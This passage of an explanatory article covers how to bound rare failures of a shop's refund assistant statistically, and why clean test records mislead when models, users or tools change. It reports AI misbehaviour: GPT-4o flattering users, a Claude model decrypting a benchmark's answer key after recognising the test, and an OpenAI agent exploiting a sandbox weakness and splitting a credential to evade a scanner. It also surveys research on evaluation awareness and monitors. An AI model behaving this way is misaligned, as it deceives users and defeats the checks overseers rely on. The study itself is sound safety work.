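| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound. But an assistant that fails on average once in 1,000 requests would pass all 1,000 trials 37% of the time, so the shop can't tell whether to expect 1,000 overpayments in the next million requests or none.

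Establishing a bound of one in a million takes about three million clean trials. The shop's suite has 300 cases and costs $2 to run, so 10,000 runs would provide that many trials for $20,000. However, repeated trials of one case are correlated, so the bound would apply only to those 300 requests, not to customers' requests in general. Writing three million different requests would cost far more. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, and the shop would then need about 4.7 million trials instead of three million.

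The 95% describes the method, which sets the bound too low at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean this assistant has a 95% chance of a failure rate below 0.3%. To claim that, the shop has to say which failure rates it considered plausible before the test.

### Starting from a prior belief

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a set of probabilities that someone gives to the possible failure rates before seeing the data. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After n clean trials, each rate p is weighted by (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the next m trials are also clean is then the ratio of two integrals over p from 0 to 1:

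∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 1,000 clean trials, the chance that the next request is handled correctly is 1,001/1,002, or 99.9%. The chance that the next 1,000 are all clean is 1,001/2,001, just over one half. For the next million, it is about 0.1%. In general, the chance that a clean record of n trials will double in length is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is about one half however long the record is.

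A uniform prior is pessimistic because it implies a 99% chance, before any testing, that the assistant breaks the limit in more than 1% of requests. The staff probably know enough to rule that out, and one way to include their knowledge is to count it as extra clean trials. If it is worth 99,000 trials, the chance before the test that the next 1,000 requests are all clean is 99,001/100,001, or 99.00%. After 1,000 clean trials, the chance is 100,001/101,001, or 99.01%, so the test raises it by only about 0.01 percentage points.

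*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a similar example for a program that runs continuously. An observer watches it run for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting another million hours. One prior that supports this conclusion gives the program, before the test begins, a 46% chance of lasting a million hours.

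Experience with similar systems could justify a strong prior. Littlewood and Strigini apply the same formula to whole products. If six earlier versions of the assistant all met the requirement, and the staff started from a uniform prior, the seventh has a 7/8 chance of meeting it. But the staff would first have to know that the six versions met it, which would take millions of clean requests per version for a requirement of one failure in a million. The new version also has to resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software. The resemblance is doubtful for language models, because updates often make some cases worse even when the average improves.

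A different kind of prior gives some probability to the assistant being perfect. Suppose the staff think there is a 50% chance that the assistant can never break the limit, and spread the other 50% evenly over all failure rates. After 1,000 clean trials, their probability that it is perfect rises to 99.9%. This conclusion goes beyond the rule of three only because the even spread assumes that an imperfect assistant would almost certainly have failed during the test. If an imperfect assistant would fail only once in a million requests, the same test leaves the probability of perfection at about 50%.

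The initial 50% is also hard to defend for a language model, because it assigns at least a small probability to almost any continuation of a text. It would be more reasonable for a few lines of payment code.

Priors of this kind rest on expert judgement. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect such judgement to remain in use, because people can rarely be certain of a claim about safety or reliability. The remaining doubt can add more to the chance of failure than the claimed failure rate does. Suppose that, before any testing, an expert is 99% sure that the failure rate is below one in a million, but has no idea what it would be otherwise. In the worst case, the system would fail on every request if the expert were wrong, so the chance of a failure on the first request could be as high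 as about 1%.

### The argument from software reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Civil aircraft rules require fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement is not excessive.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to verify by testing that a system has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system has a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait over a million years on average to see it fail, and a tester running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years. One failure would still be too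 little data for a good estimate of the failure rate.

Testers can also fix each fault as it appears and use the lengthening gaps between failures to predict how reliable the program has become. Butler and Finelli applied this method to an experimental program that failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required rate, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

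The common faults appear first, so each further improvement takes more testing than the last. Littlewood and Strigini show this with data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated mean time to failure became 3.6 times as long, while the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

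They also considered good development practice, backup versions written by separate teams, mathematical proofs, and a history of small improvements. Combining such evidence supports a stronger claim than testing alone, but they concluded that it would not provide the confidence that the most critical systems need.

In response, some practitioners accepted that nobody could measure such low failure rates and wanted to drop the numbers altogether. Aviation's certification guidance had already replaced them with good practice for software errors. Littlewood and Strigini objected that good practice doesn't show that a system meets its target. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse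 of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Readers often took the 1993 argument to set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied having proposed one. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect, and by 2011 faster computers had made much longer tests possible.

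Testers can run thousands of copies of a language model at once, and a refund request takes seconds, so a shop that uses a model for refunds could run a far longer test than the maker of a flight-control system. Butler and Finelli allowed for an exception when a system can be tested much faster than it is used. They calculated that a system that receives one input a day, but can be tested on ten inputs a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing. Their argument that testing cannot practically establish very low failure rates still holds for models that receive billions of queries a day. Showing that such a model fails at most once in a billion queries would take three billion clean trials, and a grader would have to judge every one.

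At that scale, the test becomes the main source of doubt. Littlewood and Strigini mention the test harness and the oracle, software engineers' term for a grader. If the shop's grader misses half of all overpayments, the bound doubles to 6/n. If there is a 1% chance that the grader can't detect overpayments made as store credit, more clean trials will not reduce that 1%.

### Forecasting the worst request

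Counting failures leaves out some of the information in a test. Suppose the assistant always refuses one $140 request and refuses another 99% of the time. The assistant will probably pass a single trial of either, but the second request is more dangerous. An input's elicitation probability is the chance that a single sample produces the behaviour, here 0% for the first request and 1% for the second.

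In February 2025, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these probabilities to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test. Their method has five steps:

1. The tester draws a sample of inputs, such as 1,000 requests, from the same source as the inputs expected in use.
2. The tester measures each input's elicitation probability p, either by sampling many replies or by reading the model's token probabilities.
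3. A formula converts each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
4. The tester takes the ten highest scores and plots each against the logarithm of the share of inputs that score at least as high. For 1,000 inputs these shares run from 1 in 1,000 to 10 in 1,000. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the points should lie close to a straight line under fairly general conditions. The tester fits that line.
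5. To forecast the worst of 100,000 inputs, the tester extends the line to a share of 1 in 100,000 and converts the score back into a probability.

With round numbers, the forecast is easy to check by hand. On such a line, each tenfold fall in the share multiplies −log₁₀ p by the same factor. Suppose the top 1 in 100 of the shop's test requests have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.001, and the top 1 in 1,000 at least 0.01. The value of −log₁₀ p has then gone from 3 to 2, so the factor is 2/3:

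| Share of requests | −log₁₀ p | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3 | 0.001 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 0.01 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.33 | 0.046 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.89 | 0.13 | Forecast |

The worst of 100,000 requests should therefore make the assistant overpay about 13% of the time. If the shop had tried each of its 1,000 test requests only once, it would probably have seen no failures.

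The same line also gives the chance of at least one failure anywhere in a deployment, which can be high even when every input has a low chance of causing one. If each of 100,000 requests has a one-in-100,000 chance of an overpayment, the chance of at least one overpayment is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* reports that 86% of forecasts from about 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

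Some of the misses must have been very large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. But most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average error was less than 2 percentage points.

In these tests the researchers mostly measured the probability of one specific output, which is quick to calculate but misses other wordings of the same answer. They also ran a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies to 10,000 queries. The average error in that experiment was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when some query would produce the behaviour in more than half of its replies.

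The method can predict further than the rule of three because it assumes a particular shape for the tail. The rule of three needs no such assumption, and its bound is too low at most 5% of the time, while the method's forecasts were too low about a third of the time. The method also fits a line to only ten points, so another sample of queries could give a noticeably different forecast. The largest deployments in the study were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, so the method's accuracy for billions of queries is unknown. Like the rule of three, the method assumes that test inputs and real inputs come from the same distribution, an assumption that fails if users adapt their requests to the model.

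### Measuring smaller probabilities

The forecast needs accurate elicitation probabilities, and small probabilities take many samples to measure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of samples needed by using importance sampling. The method alters the model's activations so that failures become common, samples from the altered model, and corrects the estimate for the alteration.

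Suppose an altered version of an assistant overpays in 50 of 500 replies, and each of those 50 replies is 1,000 times as likely from the altered version as from the original. Each then counts as 1/1,000 of a failure, so the original's estimated failure rate is 50 / 1,000 / 500, or one in 10,000. Estimating that rate directly would take tens of thousands of replies from the original. In experiments, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, so a shop that rents its model can't use it.

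Angell and colleagues found that a model can give a clean reply to a query and still fail on it when sampled repeatedly. They sent 313 test queries to Llama-3.1 8B, and its most probable reply was a failure for 1.6% of them. After 10,000 random samples per query, 74.0% of the queries had produced at least one failure. Rewording a query without changing its meaning could shift the probability of failure by several orders of magnitude. For one query, it rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the worst of 25 rewordings.

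They then used 30% of the reworded queries to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was a fairly easy test because both groups contained rewordings of the same 309 originals. Results for queries about a new subject might be harder to predict.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare events without access to the weights. Their method expresses a small probability as a product of larger ones. To study very long replies, for example, it might find the prompts that produce the longest 10% of replies, search similar prompts for the longest 10% of those replies, and repeat. Three steps reach an event with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. They report estimates for models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from as few as 200 evaluations.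 But they made their prompts by converting random numbers into tokens, not by collecting them from customers, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

Another approach changes the model instead of the forecasting method. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes fine-tuning that makes extreme-value forecasts of an agent's risk more accurate.

### From a bound to a guarantee

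All of these methods estimate a failure rate or put an upper bound on it. An observed frequency, such as 0 overpayments in 1,000 trials, describes what happened in the test. A statistical bound, such as a rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence, extends the result to new requests from the same source but still allows some failures. A guarantee is a claim that, under stated assumptions, a behaviour cannot occur for any input in a specified set. A failure rate of one in a billion is therefore not a guarantee, although it may be safe enough for the purpose.

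A claim must state the set it covers and the assumptions it depends on. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) makes this a general rule, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. "The payment system never pays more than $100 against one order" has a clear meaning, unlike "the assistant is guaranteed safe".

A tester can guarantee a claim by proving it for every input in the set. If the set is small enough, they can try every input. A payment check that accepts whole cents up to $10,000 has a million possible amounts, and a computer can test them all in moments. Trying every message to a language model isn't possible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ messages of 20 tokens. To prove a claim about these messages, a tester would have to reason about the model's calculations for all of them at once.

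The other way is to enforce the limit outside the model. If the payment system rejects any refund that would take the total refunded on an order above $100, the customer can't receive more through that system, whatever the assistant writes. The shop then only needs to check a small program, not predict the model's behaviour. Littlewood and Strigini recommended this kind of design in 1993, with safety functions in simple, separate parts. They cited British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could not assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to have other protection.

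The guarantee covers only what the payment system controls. The assistant could still promise a customer $140, issue a voucher through another tool, or persuade an employee to override the block.

An outside limit that sometimes fails still helps, but its benefit is easy to overestimate. Suppose the assistant attempts an excessive refund once in 1,000 requests and the payment system misses one excessive refund in 10,000. If these failures were independent, an overpayment would occur once in 10 million requests. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for any program. The £95 refund that the assistant wrongly paid could be such a case, because a payment system that compared 95 with 100 without checking the currency would also allow it.

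### The case for proofs and the objections

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that developers of powerful AI systems aim for guarantees of this sort. Its framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the shop, the world model would cover orders, payments and exchange rates, the specification would be the $100 limit, and the verifier would prove that no sequence of refund calls can exceed it.

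A proof about all prompts is attractive mainly because it covers even those nobody can test, such as one containing the factors of RSA-2048. The proof can be about a smaller program that checks each of the language model's actions before it takes effect, rather than about the model itself.

Littlewood and Strigini raised the most serious objection before the proposal was made. A proof applies to a formal description of a system and its environment, and that description may not match reality. If the shop's world model leaves out vouchers, the shop will lose money even though the proof is correct. Bridge builders allow for such errors by making everything stronger than the calculations require, but software has no clear equivalent. The mismatch is likely to be worse for an AI system that acts widely in the world, because its world model would have to include how people respond to its actions.

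A proof also needs a formal specification, which can be hard to write. "No more than $100 per order" is easy to express as a formula, but nobody has a formula for "does not mislead the customer". Proofs can contain mistakes too. Littlewood and Strigini expected better tools to reduce these. In 2011 they reported that the tools had improved, but complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Without such a record, it is hard to say how much confidence a proof deserves.

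These objections are strongest against proofs about general good behaviour and weakest against proofs about narrow limits on money, access or permitted actions, where the specification is short and the environment is mostly other software. Littlewood and Strigini thought in 1993 that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems. A refund limit in a payment system is about as small and well understood as such problems get, but assurance about the wording of the assistant's replies will probably have to rely on statistical evidence for much longer.

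## When the conditions behind the record change

After 1,000 clean trials, the shop can say with 95% confidence that its assistant breaks the refund limit on fewer than 0.3% of requests. This assumes that the assistant stays the same, that customers make the same kinds of request as the testers did, and that the assistant treats customers as it treated the testers. Any of these assumptions can fail without the shop noticing.

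### Updates that passed their tests

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent information, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

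OpenAI's standard test results generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version while the rest keep the old one. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. None of its pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy, although it had research projects on related problems.

The A/B test was a weak check on this change because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that the update had trained the model to earn. If users like flattery at first, training on their ratings produces more flattery, and a test based on those ratings counts that as an improvement. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

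OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback for two days and could see the problem by Sunday, April 27. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when the A/B test looks good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' impressions.

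Later that year, in August and September, three overlapping faults in the software that served Anthropic's Claude models made their answers worse (Anthropic, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025). The first began on August 5, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour.

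A fault that affects 0.8% of requests is hard to detect with an ordinary test suite. Even if every misrouted request had failed, a 98% pass rate would have dropped only to 97.2%, and detecting that drop takes about 4,500 trials per version. The real effect on scores was probably smaller, since Anthropic notes that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The faulty routing also tended to keep a conversation on the same wrong server, so some users got many bad replies in a row while others saw nothing unusual.

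The second fault corrupted the output, so an English reply might contain a Thai word. The third was exposed in August, when Anthropic removed a December 2024 patch to its token-selection code because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem. The patch had also been hiding a different fault, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes gave completely wrong results at certain batch sizes. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic removed the faulty code for Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4, but its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), did not list Opus 3 as affected until September 12.

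Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic could not easily tell the first complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Its benchmarks, safety evaluations and small trial releases had not revealed the faults. Anthropic afterwards added a check for unexpected characters, developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working software from broken software, and planned to run quality tests continuously on the live service.

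In March and April 2026, users complained about Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in the product built around the models:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten long waits. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much faster replies for most tasks. Users disliked the trade, and Anthropic reversed it.
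- On March 26, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the agent lost track of why it was doing things. The change had passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by staff.
- On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. When Anthropic later removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of them showed a 3% drop.

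InfoQ (2026) reports that a user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but it describes closely matching symptoms.

| Change | Released | Fix or rollback began | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | April 24, 2025 | April 28 | 4 |
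| Misrouted requests | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 |
| Corrupted output | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
| Faulty token selection (Haiku 3.5) | August 26, 2025 | September 4 | 9 |
| Less reasoning by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
| Repeated deletion of reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

One of the two longest-lasting problems affected few requests at first, and the other made answers only slightly worse. The length limit was also a mild problem, but Anthropic found it quickly because it was already investigating complaints.

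The deletion bug is the most useful one for the shop to study. All of the shop's 300 cases run from start to finish in seconds, so none would reveal a fault that appears only when a customer returns after a lunch break. Anthropic also found that two unrelated internal experiments had made the bug hard to reproduce, one by suppressing it in most sessions. The company now wants more of its staff to use exactly the version customers have.

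### When a model recognises the test

A clean record can mislead even if the system and its users stay the same. Suppose the assistant recognises 990 of the shop's 1,000 test requests as tests and always keeps to the limit when it does. Only the other ten trials are evidence of how it treats customers, and ten clean trials give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 26% instead of 0.3%. The shop can't correct for this because it doesn't know which requests the assistant recognised.

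For this to happen, a model has to recognise tests and behave differently as a result. The evidence that models can recognise tests is strong. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all the traditional ones. How often models do so unprompted is harder to measure, because testers usually look for statements such as "this appears to be a test" in a model's reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

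*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time when the institute asked it afterwards, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But the share of interactions in which the model mentioned being evaluated without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A tester who counted only unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

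*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared models' remarks about being tested with the internal activity of six open models. It used a probe built from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned a real user or an evaluation. In every model, the probe could partly distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary conversations. But its scores poorly predicted which prompts led the models to mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models a randomly chosen direction in the internal activity did at least as well.

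Even the count of remarks depends on the grader's instructions, so a reported rate of awareness means little without them. With a cautious four-point scale, Heidari and colleagues found signs of awareness in about 3% to 6% of replies from the fully trained Olmo 3 models. When they asked for a score from 0 to 100 instead, 57% to 67% of the same replies scored above zero.

Training can also raise the rate. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI found that stated awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. Heidari and colleagues note that this work found a large increase after training aimed only at capability, so a model can start mentioning safety tests without being trained on them. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Olmo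 3, where stated awareness was about the same after the first two stages of post-training and much higher after the last, which used reinforcement learning.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, researchers suppress that awareness and see what the model does. One common method is steering, which adds a pattern to the model's activations or subtracts one. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed patterns associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more, as one would expect if it had behaved well partly because it thought someone was testing it.

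There is another possible explanation. The suppressed pattern might also contribute directly to good behaviour, in which case the model would misbehave more whatever it believed about being tested. Feng and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They worked mainly with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and requests that models are supposed to refuse:

1. They found the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences in which the model said it was being tested and the rest of its reasoning.
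2. They held those neurons at their usual level for the other sentences. With 5,000 neurons held, stated awareness fell from between 12.6% and 51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark, to at most 1.4%.
3. They checked refusals on questions where the model didn't mention a test either with or without the change. With 30,000 neurons held, refusals on these questions still fell from 56.5% to 46.4%. Holding randomly chosen neurons instead gave 54.5%.
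4. They repeated the change but preserved the part of the neurons' output that pushes directly towards refusal. About half of the lost refusals came back.

The missing statements about tests accounted for only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals, with an uncertainty range that includes zero. The direct push towards refusal accounted for 48% to 57%. The remaining 39% to 47% could come from awareness the model didn't express or from other internal changes. Awareness could therefore still have a substantial effect, but the experiment shows that steering results can greatly overstate it. On another benchmark, holding just 1,000 neurons fixed cut stated awareness significantly and left refusals almost unchanged.

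Results differ on how much models change their behaviour when they are told, or recognise, that they are being tested. Heidari and colleagues describe work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that adding or removing statements about being tested had little effect on open models' answers. Aranguri and Bloom found that such statements made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. In Apollo Research and OpenAI's experiments, reasoning about being evaluated reduced covert actions, so part of the improvement from their training against scheming may have come from models recognising the tests.

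Some of the disagreement may come from treating all awareness as one thing. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates cases where a model writes that the user is testing its ability to follow instructions from cases where it writes that the user is testing its boundaries. On a set of safety prompts, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote the first kind of statement. If an experiment increased both kinds equally, their effects could cancel out and awareness would seem not to matter. These figures are a correlation, though, and the requests that prompt the first kind may be ones the model was already more likely to accept.

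Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Heidari and colleagues summarise a case, reported by Coleman in 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 was working on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 difficult web searches. On two problems where ordinary searching had failed, the model worked out that it was being tested, identified the benchmark, and decrypted the answer key. Another 16 attempts failed. This is direct evidence that recognising a test can change behaviour, but it happened on very few problems.

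Examining a model's activations may not reveal whether it has recognised a test without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to print the symbol § in its answer whenever it took a prompt for an evaluation, and not to mention evaluations in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations with ten probes and two other families of methods, and none did so reliably. The model printed § on 99.7% of questions from an exam-style benchmark but on only 5.0% of a set of harmful requests, so it seems to have responded mostly to the exam format. Because they trained the model to react to tests, the experiment can't show whether ordinary models do, but it does show that a negative probe result doesn't prove a model is unaware.

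The shop can measure the effect of artificial details without knowing what the assistant has recognised. It could take 500 test requests that use the customer name "Jane Test" and order number 12345, and make a copy of the set with ordinary names and numbers. If the assistant refuses 98% of excessive requests in the first set and 91% in the second, the artificial details raise the refusal rate by 7 percentage points, and the second figure is the better guide to real use. Changing the names may not be enough to hide the test, however. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario was.

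### Changes in what people ask

A change in the mix of requests can change the failure rate even if the assistant behaves exactly as before. The assistant refuses only 60% of excessive requests that cite an earlier promise by staff, but these made up just 1% of excessive requests, so it refused 98.6% overall. If someone explains this tactic on a discount forum and the mix becomes 40% plain, 40% angry and 20% citing a promise, the assistant will refuse 0.40 × 100 + 0.40 × 98 + 0.20 × 60 = 91.2%. The share of excessive requests that it pays will then have risen about sixfold, from 1.4% to 8.8%.

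Slower changes, such as shifts in what people use a model for, are easier to overlook. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI wrote that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a priority. A model that agrees too readily does more damage when the user is deciding whether to leave a marriage than when the user wants a title for a slide. A record from the earlier period would therefore have understated the harm, even if it had measured the rate of flattery correctly.

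A new tool also creates failures that the old record couldn't contain. If the shop lets the assistant issue vouchers, a thousand clean trials of the refund tool are no evidence about vouchers. Those trials may no longer predict how the assistant handles refunds either, because the model now reads the voucher tool's description before every reply.

Longer runs give a model more chances to fail. If an agent has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something unauthorised at each step, it will do so in about 2% of 20-step runs and 63% of 1,000-step runs. The risk per step may also rise as a run goes on. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) reported that OpenAI's models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs.

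That report concerns an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one task, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack. The model instead followed a public benchmark's instructions to submit results on GitHub, and spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) so that it could submit them there. In another task, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program was running, openly stating that it did this to get past the scanner.

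OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It says its existing pre-deployment evaluations did not catch these failures, but it doesn't name the evaluations or give their results, so outsiders can't tell whether the model had passed a relevant test or OpenAI had no test for this kind of behaviour. OpenAI suggests that tests designed for shorter tasks can miss such behaviour.

The sandbox had also gone months without an escape. Earlier models had usually stopped when they reached its limits and returned to the user, so this record was mainly evidence of how soon those models stopped. A later, more persistent model was the first to really test the sandbox.

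OpenAI turned the incidents into new evaluations, trained the model to remember instructions better, and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it. It then replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, which caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. The improvement is hard to judge from outside because OpenAI gives no counts and acknowledges that the model may not attempt the same misbehaviour in a replay.

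### Success as a substitute for proof

People may also lower their standards as successes accumulate. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this in her 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The booster rockets were designed to keep hot gas from damaging their rubber seals, but it had done so on several earlier flights. The shuttle came back safely each time, and engineers and managers came to regard more damage as acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the people involved mostly followed their organisation's rules, but their idea of acceptable risk had shifted. Challenger's last launch took place in much colder weather than any earlier shuttle launch, and the cold made the seals less effective.

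The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI products in late 2025. He argued that companies were coming to trust unreliable model outputs because nothing had gone badly wrong yet, and were mistaking the absence of a successful attack for security.

The shop could make the same mistake with its payment system. Suppose the system blocks two excessive refunds in the first month, and the staff investigate both. By the sixth month it blocks 30, and nobody investigates them because the shop has never lost money. The staff now treat blocked refunds as normal, although each one means that the assistant broke its rule. If a developer later adds a voucher tool without a block, the same behaviour could cost the shop money.

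The analogy fits that case well because there is a written limit and a visible breach, but it fits a clean record less well. If the assistant has never attempted an excessive refund, the staff have no deviance to normalise, and any mistake they make would be applying the record to conditions it doesn't cover. Many language-model behaviours also have no agreed limit. Before April 2025, for example, OpenAI had no launch test with a limit on flattery, so there was no limit for repeated breaches to weaken.

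Space shuttles had flown 24 successful missions before the Challenger disaster, a record compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%. A popular assistant can handle 24 conversations in a second, so its successes are much better evidence of a low failure rate, as long as conditions stay the same. The danger is that conditions will change, as they did when Challenger launched in unusually cold weather.

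The incident reports don't fit the pattern neatly either. The GPT-4o launch comes closest, since testers sensed a problem but couldn't quantify it, and OpenAI went with the favourable numbers. But the testers' unease was new, and OpenAI acted on the problem within days. Anthropic's slow response to early complaints looks more like difficulty separating signal from noise than gradual acceptance of bad results.

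### Writing down what a result covers

A result is less likely to outlive its conditions if the shop records those conditions with it. Instead of "the assistant respects the refund limit", the staff could write:

"From November 2 to 6, 2026, the assistant handled 1,000 different refund requests and never paid more than $100 on any of them. We drew the requests from October's customers. All were in English and in dollars, with at most ten messages and no break longer than an hour. File 14 lists the model version, system prompt, tools and settings. This result expires on December 6, or earlier if any of those change."

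The note gives a colleague a way to see that the result doesn't apply to a customer who pays in pounds. The staff should also agree in advance what each kind of change requires:

| What changed | What the shop runs before relying on the record again |
|---|---|
| Model version | The whole suite on both versions, and a new exploratory session |
| Any line of the system prompt | The whole suite on every model that uses the prompt |
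| A new tool | The whole suite, with added cases that could involve the tool |
| Serving software or hardware | The whole suite through the live service, at busy and quiet hours |
| Mix of customers | New cases for any kind of request without a measured rate |
| Nothing that the shop knows of | The whole suite by the expiry date |

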